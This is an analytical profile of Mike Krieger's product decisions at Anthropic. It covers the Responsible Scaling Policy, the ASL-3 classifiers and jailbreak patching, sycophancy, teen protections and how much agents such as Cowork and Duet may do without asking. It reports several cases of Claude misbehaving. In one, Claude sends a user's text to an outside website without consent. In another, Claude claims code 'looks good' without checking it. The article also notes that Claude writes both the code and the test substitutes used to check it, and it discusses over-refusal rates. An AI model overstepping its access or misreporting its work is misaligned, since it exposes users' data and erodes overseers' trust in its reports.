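# Mike Krieger on weighing product decisions against safety at Anthropic

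## Krieger's jobs at Anthropic and the safety rules his products had to meet

Mike Krieger is a Brazilian-born software engineer who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram and has worked since May 2024 at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude. He was chief product officer until January 2026, when he moved to Anthropic Labs, the group that builds experimental products on Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Anthropic also sells subscriptions and software services in a crowded market, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. Its product staff therefore must often choose between releasing something useful soon and holding it back until someone has checked what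 harm it could do. Most of the public record of how Krieger makes that choice comes from his own interviews.

### From Instagram to Anthropic

Krieger moved from São Paulo to California in 2004 to study at Stanford, where he concentrated on how people interact with computers. According to Nichols in *Instagram CTO to Anthropic Labs*, he then spent a year and a half as a designer and front-end engineer at the start-up Meebo before founding Instagram with Kevin Systrom in 2010 and leading its engineering. Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion. Krieger stayed until 2018, by which time the app had more than a billion users.

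Krieger gave his fullest account of what he learned at Instagram in a September 2024 interview on the podcast Decoder, which The Verge published as an edited transcript titled *Anthropic's Mike Krieger wants to build AI products*. He said some of Instagram's early decisions to ship a week sooner, with features missing, were "existential to the company". He also said that anyone who builds a commenting system has to build the bullying filter as well. He took both habits to Anthropic, where shipping early can conflict with building safeguards.

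In between, Krieger and Systrom spent about three years on Artifact, a news app that used machine learning to recommend articles. In mid-2023, because growth was too slow, they listed the ideas they would feel foolish not to have tried. They spent the rest of the year trying them and closed the app in January 2024. Yahoo bought the technology. In a 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Krieger blamed the poor state of the mobile web, news not spreading from user to user, and remote work, which he said made changing direction nearly impossible.

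Krieger told The Verge that he had wanted the things he liked about founding a company without having to found one. Anthropic's head of design, Joel Lewenstein, an old friend from college, introduced him to the team. Krieger found a strong research group whose product work had barely begun, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told him he felt like the eighth co-founder the company had never had. Later in the conversation, when the interviewer raised Instagram's effects on teenage girls, Krieger said that if he was going to work on AI, he wanted a company where the risks and their mitigation were part of the founding story. He also liked that Claude produced only text and code, which kept him away from some of the angriest disputes over AI and creative work. Krieger was four months into the job and speaking for his new employer when he gave these reasons, and the opportunity to build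 seems to have mattered to him at least as much as the safety record.

### What he ran

As chief product officer, Krieger ran product engineering, product management and design. In September 2024 these teams had just over 100 of Anthropic's roughly 700 staff. He oversaw the Claude apps, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, and a small early version of Labs. Krieger compared Anthropic to a crab with one oversized claw, with research as the big claw. The research side trained the models and included the teams that studied their safety.

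Krieger hoped to avoid doubling the product team, partly because he thought 500 engineers at Instagram had got no more done than 250. But product and engineering grew from about 30 people when he arrived to several hundred by the autumn of 2025, according to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, a newsletter report on an interview from May 2026. By then, he said, the job had moved outside what his coach calls his "zone of competence", and he told Daniela Amodei that he wanted to leave and start a company. Instead, he stayed to run a new version of Labs.

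The public explanation at the time included none of that. Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, quoted a statement from Krieger that model abilities were advancing so fast that "the window to shape how they're used is now". Both accounts can be true, but the later one is more personal and less flattering to the company, so it is more useful for understanding why a product chief would give up most of his staff.

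Labs had started in mid-2024 with two people. That September, Krieger described it as designers and engineers placed as early as possible in the research process, so that they could prototype while a new ability was still taking shape. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Introducing Labs*, described a cycle in which the group tries out Claude's newest abilities, lets early users work with rough versions, and expands whatever succeeds. These rough versions are called research previews, and they are often released to a limited group of users to show how a product behaves in real use. Anthropic credited this approach with Claude Code, its programming tool, which went from research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months, and with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data.

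The group planned to double in size within six months. By May 2026 it worked in two-week sprints, mostly with former founders. Krieger said its internal mission was to "find the next Claude Code" and described its members as "advanced scouts" for where the models needed to go next. Nichols reports that when an experiment becomes a product, the people who built it move with it, because Krieger thinks a handoff can kill a project.

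Krieger had less formal authority after the move. Field reports that he became a member of technical staff, reporting to Daniela Amodei and leading Labs with Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder. Ami Vora, who had joined at the end of 2025, took over the main products with the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil. Anthropic's *Opening keynote*, a page for a 2026 company event, lists her as chief product officer. Krieger has since had a more senior title. Big Technology Podcast introduced him in June 2026 as head of Anthropic Labs, and Anthropic's event programme for October gave the same title, according to Nichols. As of the start of December 2026, that programme is the latest evidence of his post. Krieger was therefore responsible for everything Anthropic sold when he made his statements up to the end of 2025, but has since spoken as someone who builds prototypes and passes the successful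 ones on.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The most important written rule governing both jobs was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic adopted this voluntary policy in September 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Other rules cover everyday harms like harassment.

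In the first version of the policy, Anthropic defined levels of ability and, for each, a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach the next level and the matching protections were not ready, Anthropic had to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats this commitment as central to the early policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures in place.

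The step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 was the one that mattered for products. ASL-3 has a security standard, meant to keep outsiders from stealing the model, and a deployment standard, meant to address misuse by customers. Anthropic published its plan for the deployment standard in October 2024 and keeps it on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls would come first, with looser settings for vetted partners. Classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block certain inputs and outputs, would then check each exchange as it happened. Slower monitoring would look for what the classifiers missed, and a response team would patch any new jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its restrictions. The classifiers were to score an answer while Claude was still writing it, so that users would not have to wait for the check.

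Anthropic switched these safeguards on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That month it also amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and state-compromised. The change was narrow and Anthropic logged it openly, but it eased a standard just as the company first had to meet it. Anthropic had already found smaller slips when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

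Version 3.0, a complete rewrite released on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that version's structure and explains the change on the grounds that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards and the others carried on without any, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

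The argument has some merit, but any developer can make it about its rivals, and a promise to stop was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

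Much of the old policy survived. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. If it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its other binding promises are now mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on its models, including whether it thinks their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to make its case on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, and includes a section on how that case could be wrong. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to develop an internal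 method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this goal complete in October, almost three months early.

Anthropic also kept the freedom to pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.1 made this explicit after readers asked for clearer wording. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The first policy required a pause if a safeguard was missing, but pausing is now largely a matter of judgement unless Anthropic has a clear lead.

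Under the current policy, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what it means for deployment. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board, must also approve it. The procedure gives no role to the product chief or the head of Labs, so the decision is not Krieger's. He said on the podcast Hard Fork in 2025 that he takes little part in policy talks. His testimony is therefore good evidence of how the rules felt to the people building products, but not of why Anthropic wrote or rewrote them.

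In 2024, Krieger mostly felt the safety policy's effect on timing. He told The Verge that he wanted to release each new model quickly, and then saw on the schedule how much work the policy required after a model was ready and before it could be released. He said his colleagues did not see that work as an obstacle.

### The constitution and the system prompt

Two other documents shape what users of Claude encounter. One is the constitution, the statement of values and priorities that Anthropic uses in training the model. Krieger explained that it is used during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some behaviour over other behaviour, so it has already influenced the model before any product team works with it. Under its current scaling policy, Anthropic also plans to search the logs of its own AI development for training processes or data that are inconsistent with the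 constitution.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, added after training, that a product gives the model before the user's first message. A product team can rewrite one in an afternoon, while a fault in the model's training has to go back to the researchers. Anthropic began publishing its own system prompts in the summer of 2024. Krieger said users had always found ways to extract them, so the company decided to treat them "like a changelog". He preferred to have good behaviour trained in early, and he counted the system prompt as one of several layers of moderation, with a trust and safety team behind it to handle misuse and reports.

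All of this began with a chatbot in mind. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as files, browsers and email, is riskier because a mistake can become an action before anyone reads it. Krieger already wanted one in 2024. His test was whether he could email Claude a task and an hour later get back something better than a chat answer, with the research done and the first draft criticised and revised. He expected the hard parts to be dull, like managing permissions and identity. Later releases such as Cowork, which works on a user's desktop, built on that expectation.

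### A good outcome without the company

In his best-known remark about Anthropic's culture, Krieger told The Verge that at the second all-staff meeting after he joined, one of the earliest employees stood up and said it would be a good outcome if Anthropic "succeeded at our mission but the company failed". A machine-made transcript of The Verge's recording gives a slightly rougher version of the quote. Krieger added that nobody would have said this at Instagram, though he also thought many people at Anthropic would be very disappointed if the company failed.

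The story is decent evidence that in mid-2024 a senior colleague could say this in front of everyone, and that it struck a newcomer from a large technology company as unusual. But it is a second-hand account from an executive with a strong incentive to tell it, and it concerns only one of about 700 staff, who lost nothing by saying it. To learn whether Anthropic puts its mission above its business, one would have to look at decisions where the two conflicted and money was at stake.

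The company has also changed since then. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, but later fell towards $1 trillion. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relayed a report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that new hires have not come for the mission, a milder claim than the headline. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

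The rewritten scaling policy is also in some tension with the story of Krieger's colleague, who could imagine the mission succeeding without Anthropic. By the policy's current reasoning, a careful developer that falls behind loses its chance to do safety research, so keeping up with competitors is part of the mission.

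## Choosing what to build and how to measure success

When Krieger joined Anthropic, he argued for building something narrower than a product that does everything for everyone, despite the pressure to keep up with competitors. At Instagram, he and Systrom had driven their team "insane" by always asking what problem it was solving. He told The Verge in 2024 that an all-purpose chatbot was "the beginnings of a product" but did not solve a precise problem.

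### The "anything box"

Krieger thought a vague purpose also made the ethical problems worse. The interviewer mentioned a lawsuit by authors who said Anthropic had illegally trained Claude on their books, and asked whether a product could ever be useful enough to overcome such objections. Krieger said it depended on the use. If a company offers an "anything box", he said, "everything is potentially either under threat or problematic". With a specific use, a team can ask who benefits, who might lose, and whether the product works well enough to justify itself. He gave two modest examples of his own. He used Claude to write code when he was short of time, and an acquaintance used it to soften long Slack messages. He was less sure about novels, because the models lost track of characters over the length of a book.

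By the same logic, Krieger liked having a model that produced only text and code. Limiting the output avoided some problems, but writers were still suing the company, and in the same interview Krieger worried about people using Claude to mass-produce fake news or interfere in elections.

The commercial case also favoured a narrow scope. Krieger doubted that an independent company could displace the assistant built into a phone, and he thought products for work had a better record against built-in rivals. In March 2025, he said in The Verge's *Anthropic’s plan to win the AI race* that Anthropic's "critical path isn't through mass-market consumer adoption right now". The company would train the best models it could and build agents for particular kinds of work, starting with Claude Code, and would focus less on entertainment. He presented this as strategy, and competition favoured the same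 choice, so it is hard to attribute much of it to safety. Claude was still going to reach homes through Amazon's new Alexa, for which Krieger had coded an early prototype.

Anthropic still aims Claude at people with work to do, but the product has since become much closer to an anything box. In May 2026, Krieger told Sources that the separation between Claude's chat app, Cowork and Claude Code was "a broken abstraction we need to fix". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say the company began merging Cowork into ordinary conversations that September, so that users could ask a quick question or hand over a large task without choosing a mode. Claude now also makes designs and slide decks, and paying users in the US can link their bank and loan accounts to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a phone and web app that monitors a user's connected accounts and notifies them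 when something needs attention. Anthropic says it built Duet for professionals and small business owners, but it offers the app through personal subscriptions.

Health shows how far the scope has moved. Krieger told Sources that Anthropic should do more in this consumer area because Claude Opus 4.7 had made AI analysis of genetic and laboratory data "actually useful versus cute". In January 2026, Anthropic had let paying US users connect health and fitness data and had formed a partnership with the health company Function Health. Health passes Krieger's old test, since people have precise problems they want solved. But it also involves far more private data than a Slack message, and a wrong answer can do far more damage.

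### How Labs picks a project

Labs will not start a project until it has a committed owner. In Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, a 2026 podcast transcript, Krieger said this person must be willing to "break through walls" until the idea is either proven or dead. He wanted owners to believe in solving the problem, because too much attachment to one solution can be dangerous. When Labs looked back at projects it had closed, it found that on some teams nobody had really believed in the project. Every two weeks the group reviews each project and decides whether to invest more or release the people for other work.

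Krieger also tries to keep early versions small. He finds models good at adding features but poor at deciding what to cut, and Labs has overbuilt products as a result. When Claude rebuilt Burbn, Instagram's unsuccessful predecessor, in about two hours, it added photo filters the original never had. The team built the first version of Cowork in ten days, and he thought another two months and 50 more features might not have made it more useful.

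Safety did not come up as a condition for starting a project. This is weak evidence that Labs ignores it, since Krieger was discussing product work with another product builder, and a two-week-old prototype may not need much review. In 2024 he told The Verge that a team should keep asking whether a product is the right thing to launch, whether to change or constrain it, and whether to explain its limitations. But those are mostly questions for a team with something ready to launch. By then the owner may have spent months overcoming obstacles to the project, which would make it hard for them to argue for stopping. The two-week reviews could bring in a more detached view if someone used them to ask about harm as well as promise, but Krieger did not say whether anyone does.

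Some choices have to be made even earlier. Krieger said in March 2025 that if a product depends on certain data being in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, the team has to decide months before it can ship anything. A safety review that begins with a working prototype comes too late to influence those decisions easily.

### Ratings and flattery

Krieger said on the podcast Superhuman AI that many companies had bought AI out of "AI FOMO", or fear of missing out, without defining success (Fortune, 2025). He thought the best products were grounded in some measure of success. For a chatbot, the easiest measure to collect is users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its answers.

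In a Hard Fork interview, *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* (2025), he argued against making those ratings the main goal, crediting the point to a recent internal essay. He said Anthropic should use complaints to find bugs and failures, but "we aren't out here to please people". Users rate an answer on how it seems at the time, and agreement and praise often seem good, so a developer that trains a model to earn high ratings can end up training it to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Krieger also named over-reliance, manipulation and deception as risks Anthropic should think about.

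Choosing a replacement for the ratings is harder. In 2024 Krieger suggested charging customers for what they accomplished with Claude, though he admitted this was difficult to quantify. He mentioned users who hit their usage limit in the middle of a paid job and said they would happily pay another $100 to finish it. Finished work is a better sign of value than approval or time spent, but it only suits tasks that have an end, and it is little help in judging whether a long conversation did a lonely person any good.

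Krieger also cited the refusal rate. In March 2025, he said Claude 3.7 Sonnet would decline to answer 45 percent less often than its predecessor. He hoped people would see the model as a balance between reckless and overcautious ones. Users dislike needless refusals, so the drop may well have been an improvement, but the refusal rate doesn't measure whether the extra answers were safe to give.

Anthropic has also said that Claude will stay ad-free, because advertising's incentives are incompatible with a genuinely helpful assistant. That removes one strong reason to maximise the time people spend in the app, though a subscription business still needs its customers to come back.

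### Using Claude alone

The Hard Fork hosts asked what Krieger had learned from Instagram's unintended harms. He said one person misusing AI can be enough to cause grave harm. He also said Claude was "primarily a single player experience". Many of Instagram's problems at scale, such as bullying and damage to teenagers' body image, came from people seeing and judging one another. Someone who used Instagram as a private diary with no followers would avoid most of them. He added that such a person might feel quite lonely, but called that perhaps "a whole separate thing".

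He was right about bullying, but he set loneliness aside too quickly. A person who uses a chatbot alone can still form a relationship with it, and the privacy that keeps bullies out also keeps other people from noticing when that relationship goes wrong. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI faces a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths. These are allegations and cannot show how common such harm is, but they are a serious reason to doubt that one-to-one use is safe by design. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, used accounts set up as teenagers to test Claude for attachment risks, among other things, and rated its overall risk as moderate.

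Krieger saw much of this himself. Later in the Hard Fork interview, he said he disliked the prediction that most people's friends will one day be AI but could not say it was wrong. He thought people needed relationships with others who "will disappoint you and be disappointed by you". A year later he told Every about a friend who suspected his wife was jealous of the time he spent talking to OpenClaw, a personal agent with wide access to its user's tools. Krieger said people develop "really personal relationships" with such agents because the agents have so much context about them.

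In 2025, Claude had little of that context. Krieger told Hard Fork that the lack of memory between conversations was mostly a limitation of the product, but that it also made deep engagement harder. In 2024 he was already calling Claude "a very intelligent amnesiac" and hoping to fix the problem.

Anthropic gave Claude memory on its Team and Enterprise plans in September 2025, then extended it to individual subscribers starting in October and to free users in March 2026. Since July 2026, Claude has updated its memories during conversations instead of writing a daily summary. By Krieger's reasoning, this removed something that had limited users' attachment to Claude.

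Anthropic added some protections, most of them after the first release. Incognito chats, which stay out of memory, were available from the start. In July 2026 the company introduced optional break reminders and quiet hours, which resemble an idea Krieger had suggested on Hard Fork, a version of Apple's Screen Time for AI. It also added a monthly recap of what a user talks to Claude about and when, which requires memory to be on. Since August, users have been able to edit or delete individual memories, and topics such as health and beliefs stay out of memory unless the user chooses to include them. That default protects privacy better than it prevents dependence, since Claude can still remember a great deal about someone's daily life. The people most attached to Claude may also be the least likely to turn on break reminders.

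### Accounts for teenagers

Krieger's most detailed idea for protecting young people was a family plan with accounts for children or teenagers. Parents would not be able to read every chat. They could instead talk to a Claude with access to the teenager's conversations, which would point out worrying patterns. It might not repeat what a teenager had said about a parent after an argument, but it would tell the parent if behaviour over time needed following up. One of the hosts gave the example of repeated conversations about disordered eating. Krieger added that parents would still be responsible for acting.

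The design protects a teenager's exact words and gives parents a chance to step in before a crisis. But the subject of a conversation can be as private as its wording. A warning about sexuality, religion or trouble at home could expose a teenager to the person they fear, and a persistent parent might work out much of the rest by questioning Claude. The system would also have to tell a bad week from a dangerous pattern. Teenagers would take their problems elsewhere if it raised too many false alarms, and a missed danger could falsely reassure a parent. Krieger was thinking aloud and did not discuss these problems.

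Anthropic has not released the idea as a product. Its release notes up to 12 November 2026 list no teen or family accounts, and it does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude directly. As of March 2026, according to Common Sense Media, Anthropic relied on users to report their own age. The Verge reported in December 2025 that the company was developing ways to detect and disable underage accounts. Anthropic now also uses age information from app stores in certain US states.

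OpenAI instead offers teenagers a separate version of ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, describes its stronger protections and additional controls for parents. OpenAI automatically moves users into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Anthropic doesn't have to design for teenagers because it bans them, but any who get past the ban use a product made for adults.

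Teenagers can also use Claude through other companies' apps, where the developer makes most of the daily design choices. One of the Hard Fork hosts worried that a developer could build a "Fun Teen Chatbot 2000" on Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets additional guidelines for consumer chatbots and for products that serve minors, and the company says it monitors for violations.

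### Tools that help workers and replace them

Krieger told Hard Fork that he wanted to build products that "augment and accelerate people's own work" for as long as possible, though he said AI would "likely not" keep that role forever. He thought AI was still years from being able to run a company, and hoped that choosing the right products now would at least nudge things in a good direction.

One of Krieger's own examples shows how close helping engineers can be to replacing them. When Instagram changed how its app communicated with its servers, he worked out one example of the change and then gave the rest to about 20 engineers over the next month. Today, he said, he would give that work to Claude Opus. The engineer in charge gets a better tool, but the product's design doesn't determine whether the other 20 move on to more interesting work or are no longer needed.

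Anthropic's hiring had already begun to change. Two months earlier Krieger had said the company was still hiring plenty of software engineers. On Hard Fork he said it now preferred people with several years' experience. He had some hesitation about new graduates (the automatic transcript has "New York", evidently a mishearing of "new grads") because Anthropic was not yet organised to train them well and their role seemed likely to change within a few years. He would still hire junior engineers who were extremely good at working with Claude, but they would need mentors to learn judgement. If most companies reasoned this way, few would train the experienced people they all wanted to hire.

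Earlier in the same Hard Fork episode, the hosts had discussed whether graduates were already losing jobs to AI. Unemployment among recent US college graduates was about 5.8 percent, roughly 30 percent higher than in 2022, but economists had told one of the hosts that they could not yet conclusively see AI displacing workers. Tariffs and economic uncertainty were other possible causes.

The interview took place the week Dario Amodei said half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. One of the hosts said he was frustrated that AI safety researchers studied systems that might go rogue but treated job losses as a separate subject. He argued that a society with 15 or 20 percent of recent graduates out of work would not be safe, because high unemployment is destabilizing. Krieger called this "a useful nudge". He said Anthropic had one team studying economic and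 societal effects and another working on AI safety, and that the question was how to bring the two together. He gave no example of a product that Anthropic had changed or held back because of its effect on jobs.

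## Deciding how much an agent may do without asking

In an early prototype of Amazon's new Alexa, Krieger gave Claude tools for timers and reminders, one of which did not work. When Claude could not set an alarm, it set a 36-hour timer instead, "which no human would do", he told Hard Fork in May 2025. He also repeated a customer's story about someone who asked Claude for a spoken version of a text, which Claude had no built-in way to produce. Claude searched for a free text-to-speech website, pasted in the text, pressed play and recorded the result.

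Krieger told the speech story as an example of Claude being "creative and agentic", and it was. But the user had asked for a recording, and had not agreed to give the text to an outside website. This would hardly matter for a nursery rhyme, but if the text had been a medical letter, Claude would have disclosed private information to strangers while completing the task successfully. The odd timer was at least easy to notice, whereas a user couldn't tell from the finished recording that Claude had sent the text to another website.

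Krieger wanted products to allow this inventiveness when a task needed it but prevent it when a user would object. He also wanted Claude to keep a method once it had worked, because a colleague on day 70 shouldn't still be working out from first principles how to write a Word document. Reusing a method is safer too if someone inspects it, since a fixed method needs inspecting only once, while an improvised one is new every time. Without that inspection, Claude could keep repeating a method the user would object to, such as sending every text to the same website.

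### Between OpenClaw and constant permission requests

In December 2024, Krieger thought agents were still at least a year from working autonomously, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Krieger*. He wanted an agent to ask permission when it judged that an action could be problematic, and to explain why, but he knew users would not want it to ask too often. He compared them to Tesla drivers, who start with both hands on the wheel and later feel comfortable checking in only now and then. The comparison fairly describes how people come to trust a machine, though a long run of uneventful trips is little help in predicting the rare bad one. His rule also depends on the agent recognising a problem, which Claude apparently did not do in the speech example.

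By 2026 the open-source personal agent OpenClaw had made the question more urgent. Krieger told Every that he liked how it let people feel both the potential and the pitfalls of an approach he summed up as "give the model tools and let it go". Most other products let a model call outside tools only with permission, and he said they had good reasons. He thought the most interesting product question until the end of that August was what could exist between those extremes and still be useful "without being a kind of YOLO product".

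He thought a company could either give an agent access as open as OpenClaw's and add safeguards, or find narrower limits that left the agent powerful but unlikely to email everyone in the user's address book.

An agent with wide access needs safeguards that cover a huge variety of actions, and if a safeguard fails, the agent can reach everything the user has connected. Narrow access is easier to reason about but makes the agent less useful. Krieger recalled early products that gave the model three tools and mostly had to answer "no". In a conference talk summarised in AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), he gave the example of a PDF that a built-in reader cannot open. A model with only that reader is stuck, but Claude in Cowork has a virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) where it can write its own program to read the file.

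The virtual machine combines some of both answers, because Claude can improvise freely inside it. The damage Claude can do outside it depends on which files, websites and accounts Claude can reach.

### Cowork and the employer's off switch

Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, after the ten-day push to build a first version. It could read, analyse, change and create files on a user's computer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). The programmer Simon Willison had long considered Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool, and Cowork offered similar abilities to people who did not write code.

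At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use Cowork. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened it to those paying $20 four days later. That left little time to learn from a small group, though it fits Krieger's preference for launching early. Anthropic also warned users that Claude could take destructive actions, and a newsletter review, *Cowork*, noted that the company gave such warnings an unusual amount of space. Warning users is honest, but it leaves them to limit the damage themselves, and Cowork's intended users were less likely than programmers to know how.

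Krieger told Every that companies could turn Cowork off for their employees from launch. He mentioned this while explaining how Anthropic could keep changing its products quickly without losing business customers, so the switch served sales as well as safety. EMARKETER's *Claude’s new Mac ‘co-worker’ mode marks a shift* confirmed that the Enterprise plan let administrators turn Cowork on or off for the whole organisation.

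An off switch is useful to a company that has not yet decided whether it trusts Cowork, but much less useful to one that wants staff to use it for summarising contracts and not for sending them. Anthropic added a security centre and further access controls for Enterprise customers in November 2026, though several of these features are still in beta. People with personal subscriptions have no administrator to make such decisions for them.

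Meanwhile, Claude could do more on its own. A later preview let it click, type and open applications on a user's Mac, and users could start tasks from their phones. Claude looked first for a direct connection to a service such as Gmail or Slack, CIO Dive reported. In early hands-on tests, the computer control worked only about half the time, according to VentureBeat. Claude also became able to send email from Gmail. It asks for approval by default, but 9to5Google pointed out that users can turn this off, and Claude can then send a reply that nobody has read.

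### Permissions in the browser and in Duet

Claude in Chrome, which works inside the user's web browser, has more detailed rules. In one mode, Claude proposes a plan and the user approves it. Claude can then act within that plan without asking, except that it must ask before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file, and before departing from the plan. In the Cowork side panel, there is no plan to approve, and Claude asks before each action. Anthropic bars some actions, including making purchases, creating accounts and executing trades.

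Approving a plan interrupts people less, but they have to judge the steps before they know what Claude will find on the page. Approving every action gives them better information, but they may stop reading after thirty harmless requests. The outright bans avoid both problems because they do not rely on anyone's attention. Anthropic's guidance is less clear about permanent deletion, which it lists as barred in one place and as allowed with explicit permission in another.

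Anthropic says Claude in Chrome must also ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, whatever mode the user has chosen. This rule was needed in the speech example, but it would have worked only if Claude had recognised the text as sensitive. Administrators on business plans can avoid relying on Claude's judgement by limiting it to a list of approved sites.

Claude Duet, the proactive app that Anthropic previewed in October 2026, is partly connected to Krieger's work. He had led a Labs project on long-running agents, and Sources reported that its lessons went into Managed Agents, Anthropic's infrastructure for businesses that run agents. Duet handles credentials the same way as Managed Agents, so the model never directly sees a user's passwords. This connects Duet to a product that grew out of Labs but does not establish that Labs built the app.

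Duet comes closer to Krieger's first answer, wide access with many safeguards. Anthropic says Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and that knowing when to check is part of the judgement built into the app. One classifier reviews actions to stop steps the user did not ask for. Another reviews each message for leaks of sensitive information, because an agent that reads and sends email is constantly deciding where information should go. This second classifier addresses the weakness in the speech example because the model doing the task does not make the decision alone.

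Anthropic also had commercial reasons to offer an agent like this. Meta's Muse had attracted more than 10 million users in about six weeks. Shao (2026) thought the launch might be partly defensive, in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. Even so, Anthropic admitted people from a waitlist and left Team and Enterprise customers out of the preview.

### Checking the work instead of the report

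Krieger's own safeguard is to verify an agent's work by running it and inspecting the result. Engineers at Anthropic usually submit a code change as a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it into the product. Krieger tells Claude to prove, first to itself and then to him, that a change works before it opens a pull request. He told Every that without this instruction, Claude tends to read the code and report that it looks good, to which his answer was "you wrote the code. I don't trust you."

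He described the routine in more detail in June 2026, in Every's *How Anthropic Uses Claude Fable 5 With Mike Krieger*. Claude attaches screenshots or video to each pull request, so a reviewer can look through the whole interface and may spot an error screen they have never seen. Video can also show a stutter in an animation that a still image would not. Krieger wanted the tests to follow the paths a real user would take, so his colleagues gave Claude a way to log in to a test version of the iPhone app with a real account and real data.

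Claude builds substitutes for systems that are too complex to start up for every test. Krieger was impressed that it could keep a substitute up to date as the real code changed. This saves a lot of work, but Claude then writes both the program and the substitute used to test it. If Claude misunderstands how the real system behaves, both may contain the same mistake, and the test will pass anyway.

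Krieger also questions the choices behind a change. When he asked engineers why they had done something one way and not another, he often found that the model had made the choice. He wanted "proof of thoughtfulness", especially for changes that other work would build on. One engineer told him they had studied Claude's decisions in advance because they knew he would ask.

Finally, Anthropic keeps a named person, the "directly responsible individual", accountable for each area of a product. Krieger said that even if Claude wrote the code, "you need to understand the general decisions that were made". In meetings, someone with a finished pull request might admit that they don't know whether it handles a particular case and promise to find out before merging it. This is a good habit, and it works because the merge can be delayed until they have checked.

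The volume of work makes the habit hard to keep up. Anthropic staff discussed an internal claim that Claude Tag, which lets people assign work to Claude in Slack, lands 65 percent of product-engineering pull requests, according to AI Engineer's *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (2026). Krieger acknowledged in his own talk that he does not read every line of every pull request. He asks Claude to investigate the questions he would raise, and Claude explains a change's purpose and tradeoffs. People still lead the important reviews, according to AI Engineer's summary, but a reviewer who works this way has to think of the right questions and rely on Claude's answers.

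### Leaving Claude to work overnight

In the June interview where he explained these checks, Krieger said he would leave Claude with a complex task overnight and find the work done in the morning. It had usually finished by about 2 a.m. and spent the next four hours on small remaining details. He was most impressed that he could delegate such a task and "trust that the right thing will happen by the end". He added that he still reviewed the result.

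In one of his examples, which closely resembles the broken timer, a remote service went down during the night and Claude wrote a temporary replacement. This time it documented the workaround, leaving a record that Krieger could check, and kept track of the need to fix it when the service returned. In another case, Krieger ran a workflow over a weekend to translate a large project from one programming language to another. He had asked for three or four extra rounds of checking for missed features, and Claude listed what it could not carry over.

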